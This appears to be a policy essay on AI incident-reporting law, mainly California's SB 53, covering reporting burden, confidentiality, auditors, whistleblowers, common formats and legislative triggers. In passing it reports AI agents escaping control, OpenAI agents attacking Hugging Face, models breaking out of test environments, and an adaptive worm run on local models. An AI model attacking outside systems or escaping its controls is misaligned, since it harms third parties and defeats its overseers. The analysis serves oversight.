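The main objection is the work of writing and reading the reports. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed even SB 53, arguing that it made developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Near-miss reporting would add to that burden. OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which could mean more than 80 reports. Legislators would also have to decide how to count incidents. Sidhu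 and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and thousands of separate actions.

Sorting events by severity would reduce the reporting burden. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the least severe. Minor near misses could go into a quarterly list that gives the date, the control that failed and whatever caught the problem. A longer list might only mean better monitoring, as with crash reports.

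### Training, testing and internal use

The worst AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still testing the models, but much of the work on AI incidents concerns products already in use. In the month of the Hugging Face attack, Sidhu and colleagues limited their discussion of monitoring to deployed systems. GovAI recommends that reporting laws explicitly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

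Developers reasonably worry that if they had to report every test that got a model to misbehave, a company could shorten its reports by running easier tests. SB 53 avoids this problem for deception by exempting evaluations designed to elicit it. A broader law could count misbehavior as an incident only when the model acts outside the test environment. If engineers ask a model to attack a simulated bank and it succeeds, the result would go in the risk assessment, but an attack on a real bank would be an incident even if it happened during a test.

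Reports on unreleased models would also contain commercial secrets and reveal which laboratory had a model worth stealing. These risks are a stronger reason for secure handling, which California already needs for its summaries of internal risk, than for leaving the events out, because the reports may be the only source of information about models that only the developer can see.

### Confidentiality and immunity

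Legislators can protect a report by keeping it from the public, keeping it out of court, or reducing the penalty for what it describes. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that alone does not stop a plaintiff from demanding them in a lawsuit. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests giving companies that disclose near misses protection from liability or credit with regulators for good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which legally protect candid, early reports.

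The case against granting immunity for reporting is that victims may be left to bear their losses. If OpenAI had gained immunity by reporting the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have had to pay for the damage. Aviation's limited immunity is only a partial precedent, because it protects individual pilots who make unintentional mistakes, whereas an AI developer may have saved money by testing carelessly.

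A narrower protection would cover the report but not the facts. In American air crash cases, plaintiffs suing for damages already cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would keep a company's candid analysis of its mistakes out of court and leave the logs available to the victim. Legislators could also withhold protection from anyone who reported falsely or who, as OpenAI did in July, reported only after a victim had found the problem.

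Even when secrecy encourages candour, it prevents outsiders from telling whether officials did anything with the reports they received. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares jurisdictions on whether the law requires reports and, separately, on whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents since 2024. California could publish an account of each incident once the developer had fixed the weakness, when the details would be less useful to an attacker. But there are so few large developers that readers would often guess which company was involved, and a company that expected this would be more guarded in its reports.

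### Checking what companies claim

Even a candid company can misunderstand its own failure. GovAI wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, and it criticizes both the European and California systems. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but European rules did not require an outside investigation or require the company to share what it learned with other developers.

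Investigators need evidence, so the brief also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent to the company that runs it. OpenAI recognized the attackers as its own agents only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. The federal guidance calls for logs that are hard to tamper with, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and an analysis of root causes. Even a state that ordered few investigations could require these records cheaply, and without them later investigators would have little to examine.

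Routine checks need auditors, and California has only begun to regulate them. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 1 January 2029, although Newsom's September order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

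These rules protect auditors' independence but reduce the already small number of qualified auditors, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Audits remain voluntary, and one of the new laws allows an audit to help reduce a company's liability for harm. That should persuade more companies to buy audits, but it also gives them a reason to look for an auditor who will find nothing wrong. This strengthens the case for the November proposal that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

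Under one proposal in Newsom's order, auditors would check companies' documents against standards that an independent verification organization deemed adequate, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). If auditors could only compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, they would have to approve a company that did nothing, as long as it had promised nothing.

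### Protecting people who speak up

Insiders can reveal things that reports and audits miss, but SB 53 protects them unevenly. Legislators removed contractors from the text in 2025. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer could still argue that the law covers certain contractors, but a contractor who relied on that argument would be taking a considerable risk.

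Ganz and Koch are more troubled by the treatment of outside evaluators. Legislators cut protection for these organizations from the bill at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from warning a regulator, or even the developer's own board. If a tester finds that a model's safeguards against biological weapons fail and the developer releases the model anyway, she may be the only person who knows and has no financial stake in the release, and her contract may forbid her to tell anyone. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators.

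Developers would say that they share secrets with contractors and evaluators only because contracts require confidentiality. If contractors and evaluators could speak freely, companies might bring in fewer of them, and the state would lose information. Protecting disclosures to the attorney general, but not to journalists or rivals, would address most of that concern. Legislators could also require outside testing, so that companies could not avoid potential whistleblowers by doing without outside testers.

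Whistleblowing is a poor substitute for requiring companies to disclose new dangers. Ganz and Koch complain that a developer has no duty to update its published assessment of a model when it discovers a new danger. Until harm occurs, the public depends on an employee willing to risk a career to reveal it. Requiring the company to amend the published assessment within a few days would cost it little.

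### Common formats

A single state will see few serious incidents, so it would learn more by combining its reports with those of other governments. That is difficult if each government asks different questions. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European template concentrates on identifying the product, while the OECD's collects more information about how people were using the system and whether several systems interacted. They think this variety reflects disagreement about what reports are for. Some frameworks are meant to gather enough detail to explain an incident, while others only flag events that deserve investigation.

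Shared rules also save companies money. In February 2026, the Carnegie Endowment judged that harmony between California's and New York's rules had so far spared developers the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption predicted. But because the three American laws copy one another, they all leave out most near misses. Europe's list of incidents is broader, but LawAI points out that the Commission's guidelines and the Code, which both count cybersecurity breaches, don't bind companies or courts.

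Standardizing the reporting form would be safer than standardizing the threshold for reporting. If every government asked for the same dates, the model involved, the control that failed and the cause, officials could combine their records even while governments disagreed about which events companies must report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends that global standards bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union develop common reporting frameworks. It warns that voluntary reporting, which public incident databases rely on, will probably miss many cases.

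A common form could also accept reports about systems that no frontier law covers. Matias and Zhang describe an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm doesn't require a model above the 10^26 threshold, and the model's developer might never learn how someone had used it.

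### People to read the reports

All of this assumes that competent staff read the reports. Bullock (2026), who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Winter, credits the early successes of Britain's AI Security Institute partly to its funding, which was ten times that of its American counterpart. Governments also compete with AI companies for staff, as the careers of people who worked on the Carnegie study show. Michael Chen went to California's emergency agency, while Cuéllar joined Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser on the study, joined OpenAI.

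Higher pay, short appointments and fees from developers, like those New York will charge, would help the agency recruit experts. Critics could object that officials on short appointments will hope for jobs at the companies they oversee. The agency also needs the legal power to make companies answer follow-up questions, because even an expert can do little with a vague description of a model's escape.

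In terms of the earlier option example, wider coverage, legal protection and whistleblowers raise detection (s). Independent checks and skilled readers do too, and they also reduce false alarms (f). Common formats lower the price (d), while most of the other choices raise it. Legislators' willingness to act (e) depends on what the law provides for after a warning arrives.

### Leaving the next step to the legislature

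SB 53 leaves the next step to a future vote. This lets legislators weigh evidence that nobody foresaw and dismiss a false alarm, but it also lets them do nothing. Bullock admits he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to require regulation, and a reader commenting on his article thought deciding when to use the option was the harder problem.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and incident reporting might win such majorities. If Congress passed only those measures, stricter rules would need the same majorities later, perhaps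 in a less sympathetic Congress.

### Named triggers

Legislators can write a stronger duty in advance and specify the event that triggers it. For example, a law might require every large developer to have its test environments independently inspected within 90 days after any model breaks out of a test and enters an outsider's computers. Companies would know what to prepare for, and opponents who call the danger hypothetical would find it harder to oppose a rule that applies only if the danger appears. California's proposed shutdown power comes close to this, but an official would still have to decide that the evidence was compelling.

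The weakness is that a company may hide the event. If one report brings inspections for the whole industry, the company that files it is inspected too and angers its competitors. If only the reporting company is inspected, that company is punished for its candour. Either way, an engineer who is unsure whether an agent really "entered" another system is likely to decide that it did not.

The option example gives a rough limit on how much concealment a trigger can cause before it becomes worse than leaving the decision to legislators. Suppose legislators would act on 60 percent of warnings without a trigger, and a trigger would guarantee action. Reports catch 50 percent of severe cases without the trigger, but fear of setting it off could lower that share. If the rate of false alarms stays the same, the trigger is an improvement only if reports still catch at least 38 percent of severe cases.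 The trigger would also force action on false alarms that a legislature might have investigated and rejected.

Legislators can reduce the temptation to conceal incidents by choosing triggers that companies do not control, such as a victim's complaint, an auditor's finding or a model's score on a government test. They could also attach the heaviest duties to a failure to report, so that a company that concealed an escape would face closer inspection than one that admitted it. Any trigger can become outdated, and Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to change both the value of a threshold and the measure it is based on. For example, a trigger based on agents escaping from test environments would miss a serious danger from a model that did not need to escape.

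A fixed date is the hardest trigger to evade. In 1984 Congress told EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and it banned untreated waste from landfills if the agency missed its final deadline. EPA issued the last group of standards in May 1990, the month of that deadline. The threat of an automatic ban worked because neither the agency nor the industry wanted one. However, a legislature can move a date it has set, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI systems days before they were due to apply.

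### Review dates and expiry clauses

A fixed review is milder, because it guarantees only that someone looks again. It would be most useful when confidential reports show a pattern that never reaches the news. The Montreal Protocol required governments to reassess their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, with expert panels reporting beforehand. Governments could then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covered without asking every country to ratify the change.

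California's annual review of SB 53 lacks both features. It covers only the law's definitions, and legislators may ignore it. They could widen it to ask whether the reports justify stricter rules, and require a committee to hold a hearing and vote on the answer. A required vote would not change anyone's mind, but legislators who chose inaction would have to do so publicly. Lobbyists would also know the date in advance. Four years, or even one, may be a long time between reviews of this technology.

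An expiry clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This addresses the complaint that reporting duties outlive their purpose, and it may win votes from people who distrust regulators. But if legislators deadlock, the law ends, and those who want it to continue lose. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. One of the other two, a power to demand business records, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress could not agree on a renewal.

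If SB 53 expired in the same way, the state would stop receiving reports because of a political dispute that might have nothing to do with AI. Officials would hesitate to recruit experts for an office that might close, and a company with a worrying result could delay reporting it until the law expired. An expiry date would make more sense on an experimental part of the law, such as a safe harbour for candid reports. If the reports did not improve, companies would lose the protection but still have to report.
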